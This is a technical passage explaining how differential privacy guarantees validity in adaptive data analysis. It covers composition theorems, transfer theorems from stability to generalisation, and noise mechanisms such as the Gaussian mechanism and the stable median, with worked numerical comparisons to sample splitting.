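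This argument allows adaptive choices because the earlier outputs determine which algorithm the analyst runs in step j. Both products contain the same earlier outputs, so their j-th factors refer to the same algorithm. The ratio of these two factors is at most e^εⱼ, so the ratio of the products is at most e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ). Summing over all the lists of outputs in a set shows that the whole sequence satisfies the definition with parameter ε₁ + … + εₖ.

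This result is called basic composition. The ε's add up, and so do the δ's in the general version that Dwork and colleagues state for adaptive sequences.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that basic composition cannot be improved if δ must stay at zero. Suppose k queries each have an average that is higher on S than on S′ by the full 1/n, and each is answered with Laplace noise. If every noisy answer is at or above the exact average on S, each answer is e^ε times as likely on S as on S′, and the whole list is e^(kε) times as likely. On S, this requires all k noise values to be positive, which has probability 2^(−k), or less than one in a million for 20 queries.

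### Why the loss grows like √k

Allowing a small δ lets us ignore such rare events. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability on S to its probability on S′. The output is evidence for S if the loss is positive and for S′ if it is negative. Under pure differential privacy, each step's loss lies between −ε and ε, and the losses of successive steps add up. Basic composition assumes the worst case, in which every loss has size ε and the same sign.

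The simplest example is an algorithm that reports a yes-or-no fact about one data point and is right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 50.025% for ε = 0.001. Each right report adds 0.001 to the total loss, and each wrong one subtracts 0.001. Out of 10,000 reports, an average of 5,002.5 are right and 4,997.5 are wrong, so the total loss averages 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would reach 10, the bound from basic composition, only if all 10,000 reports were right.

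In every differentially private algorithm, the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 on both S and S′, so if some outputs are more likely on S, others must be less likely. Steinke uses this to prove that the average privacy loss per step is at most ε²/2, which is far below ε when ε is small. The variance per step is at most ε². Over k steps, the total loss therefore averages at most kε²/2, with a standard deviation of at most ε√k.

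The steps are not independent when the analyst chooses each algorithm based on earlier outputs. But whatever those outputs were, the next loss still lies between −ε and ε and averages at most ε²/2. These two facts are enough for the usual bounds on sums of random variables to apply.

The result is the advanced composition theorem, which *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) credits to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan. In the form that Dwork and colleagues use, any adaptive sequence of k algorithms that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private is (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where

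ε′ = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The analyst may choose any positive δ′, but a smaller δ′ gives a larger ε′. The first term accounts for chance fluctuations in the total loss, and the second accounts for its average.

For 10,000 steps with ε = 0.001, δ = 0 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term of the advanced bound is 0.001 × √(20,000 × 13.8), or 0.526. The second is 0.010, so ε′ is about 0.54. Steinke's version has a slightly smaller second term and gives 0.531. Basic composition gives a total ε of 10, which would allow replacing one data point to change an event's probability by a factor of about 22,000. The advanced bound allows a factor of only 1.7, plus an additive 10⁻⁶.

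| Steps (k), each with ε = 0.001 | Total ε by basic composition | Total ε by advanced composition, δ′ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.8 |

For up to 27 steps, simple addition gives the tighter bound. As k increases, the second term of the advanced bound grows in proportion to k and eventually dominates, so the bound grows like √k only while ε√k is not too large. With 10,000 steps at ε = 0.1, the advanced bound is about 158, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

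To keep the total ε fixed over k queries of n data points, basic composition requires noise proportional to k/n in each answer, while advanced composition requires noise roughly proportional to √k/n. Suppose an analyst asks 10,000 queries of a million data points, with a total ε of 0.54. Under advanced composition, each query can use ε = 0.001, and the Laplace noise then has a scale of 0.1 percentage points. Under basic composition, the scale would be about 1.9 points. A large number of queries still requires a large sample, because with only 10,000 data points the same ε = 0.001 would mean noise with a scale of 10 points.

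### Treating the analyst as part of the algorithm

The theorems so far concern sequences of algorithms, but the game in adaptive data analysis also includes an analyst about whom we know nothing. Smith observes that the analyst in effect becomes part of the mechanism, which is why stability at each stage was not enough under the classical definitions. With differential privacy, having the analyst as part of the mechanism is an advantage.

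Bassily and colleagues define a single algorithm that takes the sample, plays out the whole interaction internally and outputs the transcript. In each round it does two things:

1. It runs the analyst on the answers so far to get the next query. This step doesn't touch the sample, so it is post-processing.
2. It passes the query to the mechanism, which computes a noisy answer from the sample. This is one more differentially private step, so composition covers it.

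After k rounds, the whole transcript is therefore differentially private, with the parameters that the composition theorem gives for k steps. This holds however the analyst picks queries, even if the analyst knows the population exactly, as long as the analyst learns about the sample only through the mechanism's answers.

Whatever the analyst does next with the transcript is again post-processing, so the next query is itself the output of a differentially private algorithm. Suppose the laboratory adds Laplace noise to the 1,000 scores in the majority-vote attack. The analyst may still flip the classifiers and take the vote, but replacing any one labelled test picture now has only a limited effect on the probability of any particular final classifier. This guarantee doesn't require listing the 2^1,000 patterns of flips, or guessing what a psychologist would have tested if the data had looked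 different.

The argument fails if the analyst also learns about the sample in some other way. Suppose one team publishes a table of exact averages from a dataset, and a second team queries the same dataset through a differentially private mechanism. The second team's choices may depend on the table, and the mechanism's noise does not protect against that dependence.

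## From stability to generalisation: the transfer theorem

When a differentially private mechanism answers an analyst's queries, the whole transcript is differentially private, and so is any new query the analyst derives from it. The transfer theorem uses this stability to show that if a differentially private mechanism's answers are close to the empirical averages, they are also close to the population averages, however the analyst chooses the queries.

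A mechanism is (α, β)-sample accurate if, for every analyst, all k answers lie within α of the empirical averages with probability at least 1 − β. It is (α, β)-population accurate if the same holds for the true averages under the distribution P. A designer who adds noise from a known distribution can calculate the sample accuracy in advance, but cannot calculate the population accuracy directly because P is unknown. The theorem therefore derives population accuracy from sample accuracy and stability.

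Sample accuracy and stability are both necessary. Exact averages have perfect sample accuracy, but a majority vote built from them can still overfit. A mechanism that answers 0.5 to every query is perfectly stable, but its answers are useless because they don't depend on the data.

The theorem took about a decade to reach its present form. Bassily and colleagues trace the idea to Frank McSherry, who had noticed by 2008 that a query chosen by a differentially private algorithm has nearly the same expected value on the sample as on the population. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proved that the two values are close with high probability, not just on average, which made the result usable for many queries. Bassily and colleagues then found the best possible dependence on the stability parameters and extended the theorem to more general queries. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization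 Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gave a shorter proof with much better constants.

### Swapping one data point for a fresh one

Suppose W is an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that takes the sample S and outputs a statistical query q. W can be the analyst and the mechanism combined, with q as the query the analyst asks next. McSherry's observation is that

| E[q(S)] − E[q(P)] | ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ

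where E denotes the average over the draw of the sample and the random choices of W. The proof compares W's output on S with its output on a sample in which a fresh point replaces one of the originals.

1. The empirical average q(S) is the mean of q(x₁), …, q(xₙ), so it is enough to bound E[q(xᵢ)] for each i.
2. Draw one more point x′ from P, and let S′ be the sample S with xᵢ replaced by x′. Let q′ be the query that W outputs on S′. For any number z, the queries that give xᵢ a value above z form a set of possible outputs, so differential privacy gives Pr[q(xᵢ) > z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[q′(xᵢ) > z] + δ.
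3. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the integral, over z from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds z. Integrating both sides of the inequality gives E[q(xᵢ)] ≤ e^ε · E[q′(xᵢ)] + δ.
4. W produced q′ without access to xᵢ, so xᵢ is a fresh point relative to q′, and E[q′(xᵢ)] = E[q′(P)]. Since S′ has the same distribution as S, this also equals E[q(P)].

These steps show that E[q(S)] ≤ e^ε · E[q(P)] + δ. Because q(P) is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most E[q(P)] + e^ε − 1 + δ. Applying the same argument to the query 1 − q gives the bound in the other direction.

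The swap in step 4 restores the independence that adaptive reuse destroys, because xᵢ no longer influences the choice of query. Differential privacy limits the effect of the swap.

Suppose the laboratory adds enough noise to the 1,000 scores in the majority-vote attack to make the whole transcript differentially private with ε = 0.02 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The final classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, so its average score on the test set is at most e^0.02 × 50% plus a negligible δ, or about 51.0%, compared with 60% when the scores were exact.

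### Why a bound on the average is too weak

McSherry's bound limits the bias, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. If a query's empirical average is 30 points too high on half of all samples and 30 points too low on the other half, its bias is zero.

Even a bound on the average size of the error would not be enough when there are many queries. Markov's inequality is the standard way to turn an average into a probability. Under it, a non-negative quantity with mean m exceeds t with probability at most m/t. If the average error is one percentage point, an error of five points can have a probability of up to 20%. The union bound adds these probabilities over 1,000 queries, and the sum is 200, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. To keep all 1,000 errors below five points with 95% confidence by this method, the average error would have to be at most 0.00025 points.

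For queries fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality avoids this difficulty because its failure probability shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Dwork and colleagues proved a similar exponential bound for queries chosen by a differentially private algorithm. Their proof swaps m points instead of one, which introduces a factor of e^(mε), and compares the average of q(S)^m with its value for a fresh sample. High powers magnify large values, so bounding this average also bounds the probability of a large deviation.

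Under pure differential privacy, q(S) and q(P) differ by more than τ with probability at most β, provided that ε is at most τ/2 and n is at least 12·ln(4/β)/τ². The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so the union bound can again cover a very large number of queries.

The case δ > 0 is harder, but it matters because advanced composition relies on it. The proof for pure differential privacy handles each possible output query separately. A particular query may be so unlikely to be the output that even a small δ can be large by comparison. Dwork and colleagues therefore group queries by their true averages, but they still need δ to be as small as (β/8)^(4/τ). Suppose an analyst wants the empirical averages of 1,000 queries to lie within 2.5 points of the true ones, with an overall failure probability of 2.5%. Then β is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per query, and δ must be about 10⁻⁸⁸¹.

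Dwork and colleagues also proved a theorem for outputs of any kind, again under pure differential privacy. For each possible output y, let R(y) be the set of samples on which y would be misleading. If every R(y) has probability at most β, and ε is at most √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), then the probability that the algorithm's output is misleading on the sample it was computed from is at most 3√β.

For any sample of random labels, some classifiers have misleading accuracy, but by this theorem a differentially private algorithm is unlikely to choose one. The theorem also applies to significance tests. If each test an analyst might choose has a one-in-a-million chance of a false positive, and the analyst uses a differentially private algorithm with ε at most 0.026 to choose a test based on 10,000 data points, the chosen test has at most a 0.3% chance of a false positive.

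### A monitor that searches for failures

Bassily and colleagues removed the need for an extremely small δ with a thought experiment. Suppose that some analyst can make a mechanism fail, by getting at least one answer that is wrong by more than α, with probability greater than β. They construct an algorithm called a monitor, which does the following:

1. It takes about 1/β independent samples of n points each.
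2. On each sample, it runs the entire interaction between the mechanism and the analyst.
3. Among all the answers in all the transcripts, it finds the one furthest from the true average. It outputs the corresponding query and the number of the sample it came from.

If the worst answer is too low, the monitor outputs 1 − q instead of q, so the errors always have the same sign and cannot cancel.

The monitor needs access to P to find the worst answer. No real algorithm has that access, but the proof only requires the monitor to be well defined. The mechanism's differential privacy holds even against someone who knows P.

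When β is 1%, the monitor runs 100 interactions. If the mechanism failed in each with probability slightly above 1%, the probability of at least one failure would be more than 63%, so the monitor would usually find a badly wrong answer.

The monitor still satisfies differential privacy with the same ε and δ as a single interaction, however many interactions it runs. Replacing one data point changes only one of the samples, so it affects only one transcript. The monitor then picks the worst answer using only the transcripts and P, so this step is post-processing, which preserves the guarantee.

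The swapping proof also works for the monitor, with one change. If the monitor runs T interactions and outputs query q from sample number t, then the average of q on sample t and its true average differ in expectation by at most

e^ε − 1 + Tδ

The monitor picks its query from one of the T samples, so the probabilities of picking from each sample sum to 1. Multiplying them all by e^ε increases the total by only e^ε − 1. The δ is added to each probability, which increases the total by Tδ. Therefore δ must be small compared with β, but ε doesn't need to shrink as T grows.

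At least half the time, the monitor finds an answer that is wrong by more than α, so the average error of the answers it finds is at least α/2. By sample accuracy, these answers are close to the empirical averages on the samples they came from, so those averages must also be far from the true ones. This contradicts the swapping bound if ε, δ and the sample error are small enough. Therefore, no analyst can make the mechanism fail with probability greater than β.

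For statistical queries, Bassily and colleagues show that a mechanism is (α, β)-population accurate if it is

- (α/64, αβ/32)-differentially private over the whole interaction, and
- (α/8, αβ/16)-sample accurate.

Bassily and colleagues' 2021 version also requires α and β to be below 0.1. The number of queries does not appear in these conditions, because the monitor searches all of them at once and the proof needs no union bound over queries. More queries matter only indirectly, by making stability and sample accuracy harder to achieve. For an error of five points and 95% confidence, δ can now be as large as 8 × 10⁻⁵. But the constants are demanding, because ε must be below 0.0008 and every answer must be within 0.6 points of the empirical average.

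### Redrawing the sample after the interaction

Jung and colleagues replaced the monitor with a simpler thought experiment. Someone draws a sample S, and the interaction produces a transcript. Suppose we then draw a new sample S′ from the posterior distribution, the distribution of possible samples given that transcript. The pair (S′, transcript) has exactly the same distribution as the original pair (S, transcript).

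For example, suppose someone rolls a fair die and notes only whether the result is odd or even. They then discard the result and pick one of the three numbers that match the note, each with equal probability. The new number and the note have the same joint distribution as the original number and the note, so an observer who sees only the final pair can't tell whether the number was replaced.

Redrawing the sample ensures that all the queries and answers are fixed before S′ exists. In lecture slides on the proof, *Generalization through differential privacy* (2019), Geelon So describes adaptive analysis of the sample as equivalent to non-adaptive analysis of the posterior. It remains to show that the answers are close to the posterior means, and that the posterior means are close to the true averages.

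**From answers to posterior means.** The posterior mean of a query is its expected empirical average on S′, given the transcript. Suppose some answer in a transcript exceeds the posterior mean of its query by more than α + c. Then, given that transcript, the answer exceeds the query's empirical average on S′ by more than α + c in expectation. This difference is at most 1, so it exceeds α with probability greater than c.

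Such a transcript therefore has a probability greater than c of violating sample accuracy on S′. The overall probability of a violation is the same for S′ as for the original sample, at most β, so such transcripts have a total probability of at most β/c. The same reasoning covers answers that are too low.

This part of the proof holds without differential privacy, even for exact averages. In the majority-vote attack, the final classifier has the same score on every sample consistent with the transcript, so if that score is 60%, the posterior mean is also 60%. The true accuracy is 50%, so the attack succeeds entirely by moving the posterior mean away from the true average.

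**From posterior means to true averages.** Differential privacy prevents this movement. For pure differential privacy, Bayes' rule gives, for any possible data point x and transcript π,

Pr[xᵢ = x | π] / Pr[xᵢ = x] = Pr[π | xᵢ = x] / Pr[π]

The right-hand side is at most e^ε, because fixing one sample point to be x changes the probability of any transcript by at most that factor. Seeing the transcript therefore makes no data point more than e^ε times as likely. The posterior mean of any query is then at most e^ε · q(P), so it exceeds q(P) by at most e^ε − 1. Applying this to 1 − q gives the same bound in the other direction. Both bounds hold for every transcript, and for every query that is in the transcript or that the analyst could derive from it.

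When δ > 0, some transcripts may exceed this limit, but they must be rare. Fix d > 0, and let B be the set of transcripts in which the posterior mean of some query exceeds the true average by more than e^ε − 1 + 2d. For each transcript in B, mark the data points that the transcript makes more likely. Let p be the probability that the transcript is in B and a random point from its sample is marked, and let p₀ be the same probability for a point drawn independently from P.

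A query's values lie between 0 and 1, so its mean can rise by at most the increase in the total probability of the marked points. Hence p − p₀ is greater than (e^ε − 1 + 2d) · Pr[B]. But differential privacy implies that p is at most e^ε · p₀ + δ, and p₀ is at most Pr[B], so p − p₀ is at most (e^ε − 1) · Pr[B] + δ. Together, these bounds imply that Pr[B] is less than δ/(2d). The probability of a posterior mean that is too low is also at most δ/(2d), so the total probability of one that is too high or too low is at most δ/d.

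Adding the two distances gives the transfer theorem of Jung and colleagues. For any positive c and d, with probability at least 1 − (β/c + δ/d), every answer differs from the true average by at most

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

The terms have the following roles:

- α is the sample error, which comes mainly from the noise that the mechanism adds.
- e^ε − 1 is the distance that differential privacy normally allows between a posterior mean and a true average.
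- c is a margin for the step from sample accuracy to posterior means. A smaller c raises the failure probability β/c.
- 2d is a margin for the rare events that δ permits. A smaller d raises the failure probability δ/d.

The mechanism doesn't use c or d, so whoever calculates the guarantee can choose the values that give the best result. Suppose the sample error is 2.5 percentage points, ε is 0.021, and β and δ are both 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. With c = d = 0.001, the total error is 0.025 + 0.0212 + 0.001 + 0.002, or 4.9 percentage points, and the failure probability is 0.025 + 0.025, or 5%.

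Dividing β by a small c widens the margin of error by a much smaller factor than it shrinks β. With normally distributed noise, reducing the failure probability of one answer from 5% to 0.0025% only widens its margin from 2.0 to 4.2 standard deviations.

The table compares what each theorem requires to keep 1,000 answers within five points of the true averages with 95% confidence. For Dwork and colleagues' theorem, the table splits the error and the failure probability equally between the mechanism's noise and the gap between sample and population.

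| Transfer theorem | ε for the whole interaction | δ for the whole interaction | Sample error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues | 0.006 | 10⁻⁸⁸¹ | 2.5 points |
| Bassily and colleagues | 0.0008 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 points |
| Jung and colleagues | 0.021 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 points |

The theorem of Jung and colleagues allows an ε about 27 times as large and a sample error four times as large as the theorem of Bassily and colleagues does as stated. Optimising the older constants numerically helps, but Jung and colleagues report that the older theorems still beat sample splitting only on enormous datasets, while theirs does so on much smaller ones. Their theorem improves the constants but not the rate at which the required sample size grows with the number of queries.

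For pure differential privacy, Jung and colleagues prove a version without c or d. The error is at most α + (e^ε − 1) + √(2·ln(2/η)/n), with failure probability β + η for any positive η. The last term resembles the margin in Hoeffding's inequality and comes from showing that the empirical average on S′ is rarely far from the posterior's prediction. They know of only one way to extend this argument to δ > 0, and it requires dividing δ by n, which makes the result worse than their main theorem.

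### Queries that depend on the whole sample

A statistical query averages a value computed separately for each data point, but many useful quantities do not have this form. Bassily and colleagues give as examples how far a sample is from forming well-separated clusters and the error of the best decision tree of a given size. Replacing one of n points changes the error of every tree by at most 1/n, so it changes the smallest error by at most 1/n. The best tree's error therefore has the same sensitivity as a statistical query, even though finding that tree requires the whole sample.

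The transfer theorem extends to all such low-sensitivity queries. Since these queries have no value at a single point, Bassily and colleagues replace the points of the sample one at a time until the entire sample is fresh. Each replacement changes the query by at most its sensitivity Δ, and differential privacy limits the average effect of each change. In the version by Jung and colleagues, the error is at most

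α + c + (e^ε − 1 + 4d) · nΔ

with the same failure probability as before, β/c + δ/d. When Δ is 1/n, the factor nΔ equals 1 and the bound is almost the same as for statistical queries. A query that is ten times as sensitive can have roughly ten times the error from the terms in brackets. The bound is of no use for quantities such as the largest value in the sample, which a single point can change drastically.

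The true answer to a low-sensitivity query is its average over fresh samples of size n, which can differ from the population quantity the analyst wants. For example, the best tree for a sample fits some of that sample's noise, so its error on the sample is on average no higher than the lowest error any single tree achieves on the population. The theorem ensures that adaptive choices add little further error, but it doesn't remove this ordinary overfitting.

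The answer to a *minimisation query* is a set of parameters, such as the coefficients of a regression, instead of a single number. The analyst specifies a loss function L(S, θ), which measures how badly the parameters θ fit the sample S, and the mechanism returns parameters with a low loss. The mechanism's sample error is the amount by which the loss of those parameters exceeds the smallest possible loss on S.

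To extend the theorem to these queries, treat the excess loss itself as a numerical query:

q(S) = L(S, θ) − (the smallest loss that any parameters achieve on S)

If the loss has sensitivity Δ, this query has sensitivity at most 2Δ. The mechanism implicitly answers zero, which is accurate on the sample exactly when θ fits the sample nearly as well as possible. Turning the original transcript into one with these numerical queries is post-processing, so the theorem for low-sensitivity queries applies, with 2Δ in place of Δ. The parameters θ therefore also do nearly as well on fresh samples as the best parameters for each of those samples, and so nearly as well as the best single choice for the population. An analyst can request one fitted model after another and keep the guarantee, provided that the fitting algorithm is differentially private.

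Some papers relax the requirement of low sensitivity. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) studies queries whose value on a random sample is usually close to its average.

### Weaker stability and the limits of the theorem

KL stability and total-variation (TV) stability also compose adaptively, but they give weaker guarantees. For statistical queries, the swapping proof still works and shows that an ε-TV-stable algorithm has bias at most ε. Bassily and colleagues use a monitor that runs a single interaction to turn this into a bound on the expected largest error. If a mechanism is α/4-TV stable over the whole interaction and its expected largest sample error is at most α/2, then its expected largest population error is at most α.

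Running many interactions does not improve this bound as it does for differential privacy. TV stability allows each probability to change by an additive ε, so after T interactions the swapping bound contains Tε, and ε would have to be as small as the desired failure probability. For a single interaction, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a large error, but this bound decreases slowly as the error grows. For example, an average error of one point allows a 10% chance of a ten-point error.

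This weakness comes from TV stability itself, not just from the proof. An algorithm that publishes the whole sample with probability 1%, and otherwise publishes nothing, is 0.01-TV stable, but its chance of complete failure stays at 1% however large the sample is.

KL stability rules out that algorithm. It also implies TV stability, so the guarantee on average error carries over. However, the failure probabilities that Bassily and colleagues obtain for KL stability decrease only polynomially, while those for differential privacy decrease exponentially.

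For differential privacy, Bassily and colleagues show that no better general theorem is possible, apart from constant factors. They first prove that if an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm outputs a statistical query, the query's empirical and true averages differ by 18ε or more with probability less than δ/ε. This version doesn't involve answers or sample accuracy. It requires ε below 1/3, δ below ε/4, and at least ln(4ε/δ)/ε² data points. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about 106,000 points are enough to keep the probability of a gap of 0.18 or more below one in 10,000.

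They then construct an algorithm that nearly reaches this failure probability. For the same ε and δ, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides the sample into 100 blocks, each containing 1% of the points.
2. It publishes each block with probability one in a million, independently of the others.
3. It outputs a query that is 1 on every published point and 0 everywhere else.

Each point belongs to only one block, so replacing it can change the probability of any event by at most one in a million. The algorithm therefore satisfies differential privacy with δ = 10⁻⁶ for any ε, including 0. If the population is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the query's true average is zero, because it equals 1 at only finitely many points. But whenever the algorithm publishes a block, the empirical average is at least ε = 0.01. With 100 blocks, this happens with probability close to one in 10,000, or δ/ε.

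A theorem that assumes only (ε, δ)-differential privacy can therefore lower the constant 18 in the bound on the gap, but it cannot guarantee a gap smaller than ε with a failure probability much below δ/ε. Bassily and colleagues conclude that mechanisms needing substantially less data must rely on a weaker kind of stability or on an entirely different approach.

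## Adding noise to each answer

For the transfer theorem to apply, a mechanism must give answers close to the empirical averages while keeping the whole interaction differentially private. The simplest way to do both is to add random noise to every empirical average. The designer then only has to choose the amount of noise, which must be large enough to stop the analyst from learning the sample but small enough to keep the answers accurate.

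### The Gaussian mechanism

The Gaussian mechanism answers each statistical query q with q(S) plus a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

If replacing one data point changes the empirical average by d, the privacy loss of the answer is normally distributed with mean d²/(2σ²) and standard deviation d/σ. For a statistical query, d is at most 1/n. Over k queries, the means add up to at most ρ = k/(2n²σ²), and the standard deviation of the total loss is at most √k/(nσ). These limits also hold for adaptive queries, because the worst an adaptive analyst can do is make every d as large as possible.

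Jung and colleagues convert this into ordinary differential privacy with a formula from Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke. For any δ, the whole interaction is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ·ln(√(πρ)/δ))

With a million data points, 10,000 queries and σ = 0.008 (0.8 percentage points), ρ is 0.00008, and the formula gives ε = 0.043 for δ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of ε comes from the second term, which allows for chance fluctuations in the total loss.

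Normal noise suits long interactions better than Laplace noise because its extreme values are rarer. By the union bound, 10,000 noise values all stay within 8.6 standard deviations of zero with at least 95% probability if the noise is Laplace, and within 4.6 if it is normal.

No deterministic mechanism can fully replace the noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any such mechanism fail after roughly n queries.

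### Balancing accuracy against stability

By the transfer theorem, the error of the answers is roughly the sample error plus ε. With high probability, none of the k noise values exceeds zσ, where z grows only like √(ln k). The privacy parameter ε is about c·√k/(nσ), where c depends on the logarithm in the formula above. So

error ≈ zσ + c·√k/(nσ)

Doubling σ doubles the first term and halves the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at σ² = c·√k/(zn). The error is then 2·√(zc·√k/n). Setting this equal to the tolerated error α and solving for n gives

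n ≈ 4zc·√k/α²

Up to logarithmic factors, the Gaussian mechanism therefore needs about √k/α² data points, while exact averages need about k/α². For 10,000 queries, the mechanism needs about a hundredth as many data points, ignoring constants. Dwork and colleagues' original analysis of noisy answers gave √k/α^2.5, and Bassily and colleagues removed the extra factor of 1/√α with a sharper transfer theorem.

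The derivation assumes that the data points are independent, and the saving can vanish if they are not. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* describes samples made up of a few distinct points, each repeated many times. An analyst can identify the repeated points one by one, using queries whose empirical averages are all usually close to their true values. Against this analyst, no mechanism that adds independent noise from a fixed distribution can answer more than about n queries. With independent data, such mechanisms can answer about n².

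### When noise beats sample splitting

Rates say little about a dataset of a particular size. For a concrete comparison, Jung and colleagues combine their transfer theorem with the exact formulas for normal noise. With confidence 1 − β, the Gaussian mechanism keeps all k answers within

α = the minimum, over σ and δ, of zσ + (e^ε − 1) + 6δ/β

Here z is the number such that a single noise value exceeds zσ in absolute value with probability δ/k. The last term comes from the margins c and d of the transfer theorem, both of which Jung and colleagues set to 2δ/β.

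Suppose an analyst wants every answer to be within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The table shows how many adaptive queries this formula guarantees to that accuracy, and how many sample splitting allows by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

| Data points (n) | Queries with sample splitting | Queries with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 220 | 150 |
| 200,000 | 410 | 560 |
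| 1,000,000 | 1,790 | 11,600 |
| 10,000,000 | 15,000 | 930,000 |

With a million data points, the best σ is about 0.83 percentage points. The noise then accounts for 4.9 points of the permitted error, e^ε − 1 for 4.6 and the last term for 0.5.

The Gaussian mechanism and sample splitting need the same amount of data, slightly below 150,000 points, at about 310 queries. At that size, the Gaussian mechanism needs about 83·√k/α² data points and sample splitting about 4.7·k/α², so the Gaussian mechanism's larger constant outweighs its slower growth in k until √k reaches about 17.7. Both requirements are proportional to 1/α², so asking for more accuracy raises the amount of data needed but hardly changes the number of queries at which the two methods are equal. An analyst with only a hundred queries needs less data with sample splitting.

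Jung and colleagues plot the same comparison at the same accuracy and confidence, and include the older transfer theorems. At realistic sizes, their theorem improves on a numerically optimised version of Bassily and colleagues' bound by more than that version improves on Dwork and colleagues' original bound.

None of this helps the laboratory with 10,000 test points and 1,001 classifiers much. If the classifiers are adaptive, the formula guarantees only a margin of about 53 percentage points. To get the 2.3-point margin it would have had with classifiers fixed in advance, the laboratory would need about 5.3 million test points, roughly half as many as with sample splitting.

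### Is the guarantee too pessimistic?

Given these numbers, one could object that the theory is useful only to people with enormous datasets, because it guards against an analyst who is trying to overfit. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) raise this objection themselves in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, calling the failure to beat simple baselines a major obstacle to practical adoption.

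Part of the problem could be that the proofs are loose, so Rogers and colleagues derived the tightest bounds they could for the Gaussian mechanism and then simulated an attack on the mechanism. The simulated dataset has 5,000 points with random features. The analyst learns from noisy answers how each of k features correlates with one further feature, then asks one query designed to make the answer as wrong as possible, much like the majority vote. The attack's root mean square error over 100 runs came within a factor of 2.5 of the proven bound, even with 50,000 queries, so better proofs can gain little against a hostile analyst.

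This leaves open how much a less hostile analyst could gain. Rogers and colleagues propose checking optimistic error estimates on held-out data, and other bounds depend on how strongly the analyst reacts to earlier answers. The Gaussian mechanism also sets its noise for worst-case queries, which can be fixed without assuming anything about how the analyst behaves.

The Gaussian mechanism scales its noise to the range of a query, which is 1 for every query that takes the values 0 and 1, whereas ordinary sampling error depends on the query's standard deviation. For a classifier that errs on half of all pictures, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the error rate measured on 10,000 pictures is typically off by half a percentage point. For one that errs on 1% of pictures, the standard deviation is 0.0995, and the measured rate is typically off by a tenth of a point. The mechanism adds the same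 noise to both answers, so the noise is larger relative to sampling error in the second. Good classifiers and rare diseases both produce such low-variance queries, so this loss of accuracy matters in practice.

### The median of many small samples

Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median*, gave the first method whose error scales with a query's standard deviation while the sample size still grows only like √k. Their mechanism works as follows:

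1. Before the first query, divide the sample into groups of t points each.
2. For each query, compute the answer separately on every group.
3. Use a differentially private algorithm to return an approximate median of these answers.

Replacing one data point changes the answer of only one group. However far that answer moves, the median shifts by at most one place in the ordered list. The private algorithm therefore has to hide a change in rank, and the size of the query's range hardly matters. Over k queries, composition requires it to add noise of roughly √k places to the rank, so there must be somewhat more than √k groups for the result to stay in the middle half of the list. With t data points per group, the sample size is about t·√k, times logarithmic factors.

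With high probability, every answer is then within 2·s/√t of the truth, where s is the standard deviation of the query, plus a rounding error that is easy to make tiny. With groups of t = 10,000 points, 2·s/√t is 1 percentage point for the classifier that errs half the time and 0.2 points for the one that errs 1% of the time.

The method also works for estimates that are not averages. An analyst may submit any procedure that turns t data points into a number, and the mechanism returns a value within the middle half of the results that the procedure would give on fresh data. The guarantee holds even if those results have infinite variance.

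The disadvantage is that each run of the procedure has only t points. Suppose the analyst wants to know the lowest loss that any model in some class can achieve. The best model for a small group fits more of the noise in its data than the best model for the whole sample does, so every group's estimate is biased in the same direction, and taking the median does not remove the bias. Feldman and Steinke compare their method with adding noise to the estimate from the full sample, and find that either can be better for this problem.

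### Noise that follows the variance

A more natural idea is to keep the Gaussian mechanism and add less noise to low-variance queries. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, do this by using noise with variance

max( s²/t, k/n² )

where s² is now the variance of the query on the sample and t is about n/√k, up to a logarithmic factor. The noise is what an analyst would see if each answer were an average over t fresh data points. The second term is a floor. Without it, a query that equals 0 on every sample point would have no variance and get an exact answer, and the analyst would learn for certain that no sample point has the property in question.

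Differential privacy cannot show that this much noise is enough, because its guarantee depends on the data point that affects the answer most. If a classifier errs on 1% of the sample, leaving out a picture it mislabels changes the error rate by 0.99/(n − 1), almost as much as any point can change any average. Leaving out one of the many it labels correctly changes the rate by only 0.01/(n − 1).

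Feldman and Steinke therefore measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the algorithm's output on the full sample and its output with point i left out, and average it over all n choices of i. Leaving out a point with value x changes the empirical average by (x − q(S))/(n − 1), and the mean square of this change is s²/(n − 1)². For normal noise with a fixed variance, the divergence is the squared change divided by twice that variance. If the variance is s²/t, the s² cancels, and the mean divergence is about t/(2n²) for every query. But s² also changes when a point is left out, and after accounting for this, Feldman and Steinke obtain t/n².

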